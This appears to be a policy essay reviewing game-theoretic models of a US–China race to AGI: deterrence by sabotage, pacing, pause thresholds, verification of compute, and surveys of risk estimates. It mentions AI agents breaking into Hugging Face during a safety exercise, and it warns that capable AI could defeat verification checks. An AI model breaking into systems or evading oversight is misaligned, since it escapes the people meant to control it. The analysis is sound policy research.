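Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power will let a rival try to build an AI that could dominate the world, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Other states would try to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would leave a state little reason to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

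They don't expect the shared danger to restrain the racers without such a threat. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in a race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million.

The sabotage could start with spying and hidden tampering. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a model during training. A state could then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think these threats already exist, because a data centre above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred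 billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the dangers of a race because the attacks could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of such attacks will make it unnecessary to carry them out.

Tan's model gives a rough idea of how reliable the threat would have to be. Suppose each state can stop the other's deployment with probability *m*, and a state whose project is stopped still pays *I*. The catastrophe cancels out again, because it is equally likely whichever state tries to deploy. With *S* = 0, the trigger is:

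*I* / ((1 − *m*)*π*)

If sabotage works half the time, the trigger only doubles, from 12.5 to 25. Sabotage would have to work at least 87.5% of the time to deter a state from deploying an AGI worth 100, and almost 99% of the time for an AGI worth 1,000. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which could make racing less attractive. It also doesn't count the dangerous systems that even unreliable sabotage would stop before deployment.

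Sabotage is reliable only if each side knows what the other is building and has a way to stop it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions for a stable standoff. These conditions may not last. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could improve surveillance and security enough to make secret sabotage impossible. If cyberattacks also stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a government might have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting it finish building AGI.

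Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the standoff stable. States could agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They could build large data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. Inspections could show which data centres were running only ordinary services, and might be done by AI systems that reveal only whether a site is following the rules. Both sides might also install joint off-switches.

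They also want states to prepare more cyberattacks, so that no government has to resort to missiles. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so this kind of sabotage is easy to hide, but a state whose run failed by chance could also blame its rival and retaliate.

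## Whether one country's pause lowers the danger and can be seen

The cancellation in Tan's model depends on one state being about to deploy AGI. Tan treats a rival's acceleration as "the default", not as a choice the other state might influence. The result is quite different if both states can wait.

### Adding the option to wait

In the earlier example, AGI is worth 100, the chance of control is 80%, deployment lowers a state's payoff by 10 and a catastrophe would lower each state's by 1,000. Tan's paper gives no payoff for the case in which neither state deploys. The table shows state A's payoffs for Tan's two outcomes and for this third one, which has an assumed payoff of 0 because neither state wins or risks anything.

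| | B waits | B is about to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −200 |
| **A deploys first** | −130 | −130 |

A does better to wait if B waits (0 against −130), but to deploy first if B is about to deploy (−130 against −200). Tan's race becomes a trust game once the extra outcome is included.

A should wait if it is more than 35% sure that B will. If the harm from the catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, deploying first gives −1,930 and following gives −2,000, so A needs to be only 3.5% sure. A larger catastrophe therefore greatly reduces the trust A needs in a rival that might wait, though it doesn't change A's best response to a rival that is about to deploy.

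The suicide region is also more hopeful once both states can wait. Suppose AGI is worth 300. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000, a state gains 30 by deploying even when its rival waits, so it deploys whatever the rival does. If the loss would be 10,000, the same state loses 1,770 by deploying while its rival waits, so both can hold back. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. When both states can wait, that region is exactly the range in which they are playing a trust game, so a worse catastrophe also widens the range in which mutual restraint can last.

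Waiting may be worth more than 0, because the chance of control in Tan's model rises as researchers get more time. If one period of research makes control 80% likely, a second period of the same length raises that to 96%. The leader would then expect to gain 46 instead of losing 130. The follower would still lose 40, so each state would still want to go first, but they would be competing to deploy a much safer system.

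Both versions of the race could be accurate at different times. Two states that are years from AGI can both wait, but a state whose rival has a finished system ready may not be able to. A pause by one state may achieve little if it doesn't lead the other to pause, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. A state that takes precautions alone may face the same hazards from other countries' systems, and will have weakened its own AI industry.

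### A race in which the leader sets the danger

In Tan's model, each state decides once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and can respond to each other.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research raises a safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle without risk, at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A firm at the threshold can stay level with it by advancing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If the firm races instead, its capability rises further and further above the threshold.

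The risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. The risk is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, it rises or stays constant as that firm advances further. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In this model, therefore, a follower that pauses makes nobody safer unless it would otherwise have taken the lead. A leader that slows down reduces the risk only until the follower catches up. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China keeps racing. If American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they halve their speed, it catches up in a year. In both cases, the most advanced AI in the world ends up six months behind where it would have been. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's rule that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead.

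Even a complete stop doesn't end the danger immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up. If the leader is a year's worth of racing above the threshold and safety research moves at half the speed of racing, a pause would have to last two years. If the United States paused with a six-month lead, China would catch up a quarter of the way through that period and begin increasing the danger again.

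The assumption that only the leader matters suits loss of control better than misuse. Brundage argued that a "good enough" model would serve terrorists, so a follower that published one could add to the danger without ever taking the lead. A careless follower might also lose control of a weaker system that the leader could have handled, whereas both firms in the model share one threshold. Either case is closer to table (b), where each racer adds its own risk, so a pause by the follower would help.

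### When pacing can last

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate *α* when only it races and shrink at rate *β* when only its rival races. They assume that *α* is greater than *β*, so both firms gain if both race.

The firms' profits grow at *α* − *β* if both race and at only *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their growth, but it exposes them to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that exposure as the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing from the threshold onward by as much as the actual, possibly rising, risk does. Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

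A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth but is safe until the rival catches up. When the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, even this short safe period is worth the lost growth, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

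| Effective hazard | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Growth is worth more than safety, so either firm would abandon joint pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both firms are better off pacing, but each races if it expects the other to race |
| Above 1 | Pacing | A leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races |

These hazards are very high. In one unit of time, two racing firms would multiply their profits by 2.7. Over that time, a constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster, and a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance. The cutoffs are high partly because profits grow so fast in the example, and partly because the firms would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

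The middle range is a trust game played over time, in which the leader gains from pacing only if the follower later paces too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader races from the start, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of its current profits. If it paces until the follower catches up, and the follower keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. Their formulas imply that it would get about 0.370 if the follower also began pacing after catching up.

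The leader therefore loses 1.5% by slowing down first if the follower doesn't slow down too, and gains about 7% if the follower does. On these numbers, the leader should slow down if it sees more than a 17% chance that the follower will join it. The leader risks little because it is only slightly ahead and can start racing again as soon as the follower refuses to slow down.

The model is harder to apply to the United States and China because neither firm in it can win a decisive advantage. In the model, the leader lets the follower catch up before they begin to pace together. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want the United States to extend its lead, and an American government that feared defeat would find it hard to give up that lead. A threat to resume racing would also do little to deter a state that expected to win outright before its rival could respond.

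Fudenberg and Koh model the players as profit-maximising firms and say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments probably care more about their relative position than firms do, which would mean a *β* close to *α*. If *β* were 1.9 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper cutoff would stay at 1. Two bitter rivals gain almost nothing when both race, so even a small hazard makes joint pacing better for both. But they can still get stuck in a race at any hazard up to 1, so stronger rivalry would make trust matter over a much wider range of hazards.

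Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. But safety research can't guarantee restraint on its own. When the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the racers.

Restraint can also fail when it starts late. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader in the model keeps racing even when the follower would cooperate. Pausing would require the leader to give up years of growth while it waited for safety research, and it would still be in danger for most of that time.

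### How quickly a breach must come to light

In the analysis so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. But real companies often have internal models more advanced than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the new model.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build up a lead before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't undo the lead, and the firm that cheated keeps earning higher profits until a disaster happens. The longer the rival takes to notice, the bigger the lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat.

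Whatever the lag, joint pacing fails below the lower cutoff and can last above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. This middle result also requires that the hazard never rise above the upper cutoff, however far capabilities get ahead of safety. The table applies their condition to the earlier values of *α*, *β* and *g*, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold.

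| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing lasts | If one unit of time is a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 7 months |

The greater the danger, the longer the lag can be, because a country that cheats is more likely to be harmed by the disaster it helps to cause. Faster progress means the lag must be shorter. If AI progressed twice as fast, so that one unit of time were six months, the lags in the last column would be half as long. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why checks quick enough for today's AI might be too slow once AI began to speed up its own development.

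Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follow their internal work. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies would do this. But the evaluators' findings about American companies would reassure China only if Beijing received and believed them. The United States would need the same assurance about Chinese companies.

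Openness looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint with their own, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. Near the end of a race, openness could still set off the last-minute rush that Tan warns of.

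The model may understate the danger of secrecy because it treats an internal AI system as harmless until its developer deploys it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise. A secret project could therefore endanger both countries before it deploys anything.

### What an outsider can see

Whether the lag between two countries can be short enough depends on what each can learn about the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that states can use satellite images and spying to track a rival's investment in chips and electricity. The largest models at the time needed tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create, so a big new project was hard to hide completely.

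A satellite can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. The same chips could answer customers' questions one week and train a more powerful model the next. A government that wanted to confirm a pause would need to tell these uses apart, because few countries would agree to switch off the AI their businesses already rely on.

A country might also have undeclared data centres. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that these would be hard to find, and that governments should track the chips themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of their work says that verifying a halt would require knowing where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting AI can do.

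Watching only the biggest sites may not be enough. Harack and colleagues assume that companies will be able to train one model across many smaller data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to work out whether several modest projects in different places were parts of one large project.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect. They let a developer get more out of the same chips, and researchers can write them in a little code or remember the main ideas. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine are meant for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so they would miss many of the smaller experiments that test new algorithms.

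A state could stop its large training runs while its researchers carried on with small experiments. If their discoveries every year halved the computing power needed for a given result, then after a two-year pause the state's old chips could do what would once have taken four times as many. An inspector who counted the chips correctly would still miss this progress.

Internal models create a similar problem, because testing the products a company sells reveals nothing about the more capable systems it has not released. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' questions and give misleading answers.

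Pacing is probably harder to verify than a complete halt to large training runs. Inspectors checking a halt need to know that nobody is training a large new model. Pacing also requires them to measure how capable each new model is and compare that with what safety researchers can handle. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that would make AI safe as a separate unsolved problem, partly because today's tests of dangerous abilities are limited.

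### Checking computations without revealing them

Detailed checks could expose secrets, because the records that would prove a company had not trained a new model might also contain its algorithms, its customers' data or military plans. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) says that verification methods that are both trusted and confidential could help reduce tension in an AI arms race.

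Harack and colleagues describe how this might work. If the United States wanted to show China that a data centre was only running existing models, equipment in the data centre would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the programs and data that passed through it. China couldn't reconstruct the data from the code, and the United States couldn't substitute different data later without producing a different code.

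The United States would then take the original data to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and guarded together. A program there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, test whether the work had followed the rules, and report only the result. China could also keep some of its tests secret, so that American developers couldn't prepare a model to pass them while breaking the rules in other ways.

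The fingerprints could come from security features inside the chips or from separate devices on the network that connects them. Some advanced chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, already have suitable features, known as confidential computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected computer code together and ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another.

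Harack thinks this approach is probably good enough to check commercial models. However, the industry did not design confidential computing to resist great powers, and he thinks it could be foolish to assume that the United States or China couldn't break it. An agreement between the two would face that threat. A successful demonstration among organisations that want to cooperate is also weak evidence that the approach would work if one of them tried to cheat.

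New security features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. Each country would also worry that the other had hidden something in the design, and engineers can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate network devices look more promising because they can use simpler parts that both countries can inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to install them after several months of focused work, but say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale.

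### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues compare six ways to catch a country that breaks an agreement.

| Method | How it could reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
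| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a site's measured activity with its declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to do the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a breach confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence services | Spies and hackers look for secret work | Other countries may not be able to confirm what they find |

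The three methods that rely on people are closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of these technologies have not been built or thoroughly tested. Their working paper, which draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts, had not been peer reviewed.

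Weak methods can be much stronger in combination. If each of the six methods independently had a 30% chance of catching a breach, together they would have an 88% chance. But they might not be independent. A government that staffed a secret project only with people it trusted could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and some of the spying at once. If all three failed completely, the chance would fall to 66%.

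Harack and colleagues judge that in 2025 nobody could verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that this would be possible after five years of serious effort. They consider some other agreements easier. For example, states could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared project, and could share knowledge of AI's dangers if they accepted some risk of misuse. They think agreements on AI weapons would be much harder, and expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

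These ratings are expert judgements, not the results of trials. They are more persuasive because the report starts from pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and extensive military use of AI. But they depend on governments deciding to do the work. In April 2026, Harack still thought a more complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

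The speed of verification matters as well as its accuracy. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could agree to check computations after a delay, so that the information is less sensitive when inspectors see it. Fudenberg and Koh's result limits how long that delay can be. In the table of lags above, if one unit of time is a year, a six-month delay would be short enough to sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9 but too long at 0.75.

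More capable AI could make the checks less reliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build methods that a highly capable AI system can't defeat, and that work on some of them needs to begin early. A pause that began before AI reached that level would give engineers more time to build and test these methods. But the two governments would at first have to rely on the methods they already have, mainly spying, interviews and whistleblowers.

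## How bad a catastrophe must be before pausing pays

Even perfect inspections would achieve little if both states preferred to race. A state has its own reason to keep to a pause only if its fear of catastrophe, relative to its fear of defeat, is strong enough to make it give up the chance of winning alone. Abraham and colleagues at RAND and Roussel and colleagues have each calculated how strong that fear must be. Both find that a bad enough catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. They disagree about whether any catastrophe could be bad enough to make a state pause while its rival races.

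### The RAND condition

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two states each choose either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of the states is certain to build AGI. The state that builds it first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is positive because that state can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state is first with probability *x*, which is less than 50%. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*.

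| One state's average payoff | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Whatever the rival does, accelerating raises a state's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). But it adds the loss *c* only if the rival is at baseline, because otherwise the rival has already caused that loss. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

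(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust game if *c* is larger.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower state has a 30% chance of finishing first. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the states are in a trust game once *c* exceeds 16. It makes sense to treat *c* as an average loss. If accelerating brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, each state's loss from the catastrophe would have to be more than 160 for *c* to exceed 16. That is twice the difference in value between coming first and coming second.

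With the same numbers, a state should stay at baseline if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than 16/*c*. This threshold is 80% if *c* is 20, but only 10% if *c* is 160.

In this model, a state whose rival accelerates never does better by staying at baseline, however large *c* is. As in Tan's model, *c* cancels out, but here that results from the questionable assumption that both states lose *c* whenever either accelerates, even if the careful state builds AGI first. If the loss occurred only when an accelerating state won, a careful state would prevent it in the 30% of cases in which it beat an accelerating rival. Staying at baseline would then be the better choice, whatever the rival did, once *c* exceeded 16/0.3, or about 53.

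Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which both states earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that on average nine rounds pass without it, and each state keeps to one strategy throughout. If a state that accelerates alone earns 2 more per round than the baseline, it gains an extra 18 before AGI arrives, and *c* must exceed 34 instead of 16. If careful development instead earned 1 more per round, perhaps because customers trusted it, *c* would only have to exceed 7. Commercial profits could therefore matter as much as the prize for winning the race.

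### Two thresholds for a pause

Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe does harm *C* to each state. Only the system of the state that finishes first can cause a catastrophe. That state has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced and no chance if it paused.

Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on *σ*, which measures how much chance affects the contest. When *σ* is 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable but paused rival wins 82% of the time. Multiplying each chance of winning by the winner's chance of keeping control gives the following results for two equally capable states.

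| One state's position | Chance that it wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races alone | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses alone | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), so that a safe loss is worth nothing. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is therefore better if *C* exceeds 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6.

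If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if *C* is greater than 24.3/2.74, or about 8.9.

Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The general formulas for the two thresholds are:

If the rival pauses: *C* > *W*(1 − exp(−*k*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

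If the rival races: *C* > *sW*(exp(*k*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *s* is the racer's chance of keeping control (0.85), *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *k* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, or 1.5 in the example. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning (*W* = 0.7), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

These numbers are easier to interpret as the ratio of the loss from catastrophe to the loss from defeat, with both losses measured relative to a safe win. For any value of *W*, two equal states enter the trust game once catastrophe is about 2.6 times as bad as defeat, and each pauses alone once it is about 9.9 times as bad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity would have to fall below 0.39 and 0.10, respectively.

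The trust game covers a wide range of *C*, and the trust it requires falls sharply as *C* rises. With *W* = 1, a state should pause at *C* = 2 only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too. At *C* = 5, it needs to be only 20% sure. A government could therefore do much to make a pause possible by convincing its rival that the catastrophe would be worse than the rival thinks, even if neither would ever pause alone.

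### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

If one state is ahead, a fourth result is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and racing would mostly add danger, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 as before. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of finishing first rises from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race. The formulas give three ranges for *C*:

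| Loss from catastrophe (*C*) | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.4 | Races | Races |
| About 1.4 to 3.6 | Pauses | Races |
| Above about 3.6 | Pauses | Pauses |

With a lead this large, there is no trust game. Once *C* exceeds 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard pauses too once *C* reaches 3.6. If the two states were equal, *C* would have to reach 8.9 before a mutual pause became the only equilibrium.

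This supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's view that a country can use its lead to be more cautious. But the leader in the example pauses despite a 38% chance that its rival will finish first. The laggard is also the state most likely to cause a disaster in the middle range, so an American pause would leave China's safety practices as the main source of danger.

### What a pause means

In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing is closer to careful development than to the moratorium the paper sets out to defend. If both states pause, one of them still wins and builds a safe superintelligence. A state that pauses alone beats its racing rival 18% of the time.

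The upper threshold depends entirely on that 18%. If a state that stopped work could never win against a racing rival, the risk of catastrophe would be 15% whether it raced or not, and pausing alone would not be worthwhile however large *C* was. Tan reaches the same conclusion, that a state can't lower the danger by waiting. The two papers differ on pausing alone mainly because a careful state can finish first in only one of them.

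The lower threshold is more robust. If a pause stopped all work on superintelligence, a state racing alone would always win. If both states also valued the present situation halfway between winning and losing, each would keep to a pause as long as its rival did, once *C* exceeded about 2.3. But each would have to trust the other to pause, however bad the catastrophe was.

Fear of losing makes mutual restraint harder under some definitions of a pause but not others. In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the harm of defeat again does not affect a state's choice when its rival holds back. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the game becomes a trust game once catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. In the other two models, a restrained rival may still build AGI first, so a state that fears defeat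 has a reason to speed up even when its rival is careful. If two states fear each other's victory, a full halt could therefore be easier to sustain than a slower race, provided each could verify that the other had stopped.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that careful development removes the danger completely. If a careful winner still had a 10% chance of losing control, racing would add much less danger, so the thresholds would rise from 1.6 to 6.0 and from 8.9 to 28.6. A pause is worth less if researchers don't know how to use the extra time.

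Their model is played only once and ends when one state succeeds. They acknowledge that the loser might later build its own superintelligence, and that states can change course during a race, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In a longer race, they expect a state to pause until it would gain more by getting ahead of its rival than by doing further safety work.

### How the 15% affects the result

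The model uses a 15% chance that a racing state will lose control of a superintelligence it has built. This figure is a judgement based on surveys that asked other questions. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a recent survey gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. They also cite an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), in which four groups of experts questioned in 2012 and 2013 put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. A merely bad outcome is not necessarily a loss of control, and these experts answered a decade before today's AI systems existed.

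The choice matters because the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. The table shows how changing the risk affects equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The last column holds the speed gain at its original level.

| Risk if a racing state wins | Thresholds in the original model | Thresholds if the gain in speed is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
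| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21.3 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the original model, a more dangerous race makes a state less willing to pause alone, because the extra danger also makes the rival faster. That may be true if states choose how many precautions to skip. But a government that learned only that AI was harder to control than it had thought would be in the position shown in the last column, and would be more willing to pause.

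The results are just as sensitive to *σ*. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, while halving it to 0.05 raises them to 2.2 and 53. *σ* measures how much luck can make up for a lack of speed, and nobody knows how much that is. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their model.

The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight, but the pattern behind them is more reliable. In nearly all these examples, a catastrophe has to be several times worse for a state to pause alone than for it to join a pause. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence.

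### Sabotage and commercial prizes

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models another form of competition between the United States and China, in which each can cooperate with the other or sabotage it. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round both states choose sabotage.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes competition more intense. This is true even of repeated play, which game theorists often treat as a reason for hope.

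Only the last addition improves the outlook. When Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intentions) and the spread of dangerous systems, the two states in the model could, under some conditions, cooperate to limit the spread of AGI. Root's conclusion is more cautious than that of Roussel and colleagues, because even a growing shared danger makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

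Companies may keep racing at levels of risk that would lead a government to stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that would lose their commercial stakes in a catastrophe but ignore everyone else's losses. In the main example, they race through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit set to maximise their combined payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

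So each company would be far better off under a common rule, even judged only by its own interests. Gan finds that competition for the largest market share explains most of the extra speed, but this is partly an assumption, because Gan sets the strength of that competition so that the companies choose the racing speed. The 75% is also not a measurement, but comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model still shows that a government can't assume its companies will slow down when the danger is obvious, and may have to restrain them itself.

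### What experts and the public believe

States act on the risk they perceive, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

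Estimates in that range lead to every possible result in Roussel and colleagues' model. A government that put the risk of racing at the median of 5%, with the gain in speed fixed, would join a pause only if *C* were above 6.8. At 70%, it would pause alone even if it thought defeat was as bad as catastrophe. At 0%, it would have no reason to pause.

Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave 20% and 10–20%. These people don't all mean the same thing by "doom", which can include extinction, a permanent loss of power or a wider existential catastrophe.

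Company leaders' estimates deserve special attention because their companies are building the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". If a government took these figures as the risk of racing, the threshold for joining a pause would be 2.9 at the low end and 0.6 at the high end. Amodei's range is therefore wide enough to change which game the two states are playing.

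People who choose to attend events about AI risk tend to be more worried. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate beforehand was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers had changed the wording of the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. The audience had also chosen to attend, so its answers are poor evidence of what the public thinks.

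AI systems' estimates vary much less than people's do. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts. An official who consulted several models might wrongly conclude that experts had reached a consensus.

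Opinion polls show widespread concern, but pollsters rarely ask for a probability. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. The 2025 and 2026 results come from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author used an AI agent to find them. The two YouGov questions differed, so the higher number in 2025 doesn't prove that fear increased.

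Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would bring a stable pause closer. They point to expert statements, polls, the first international AI safety summit and new safety institutes. But most of the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, and founding an institute requires a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a race.

The surveys also mostly measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas *C* measures how much worse it would be than defeat. A general who puts the risk at 20% but thinks defeat would destroy the country might race, while one who puts it at 5% but expects the country to survive defeat might join a pause. They cover AI's total risk too, but a decision to pause depends on how much risk the state's own racing would add.

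## What experiments and earlier treaties show about shared dangers

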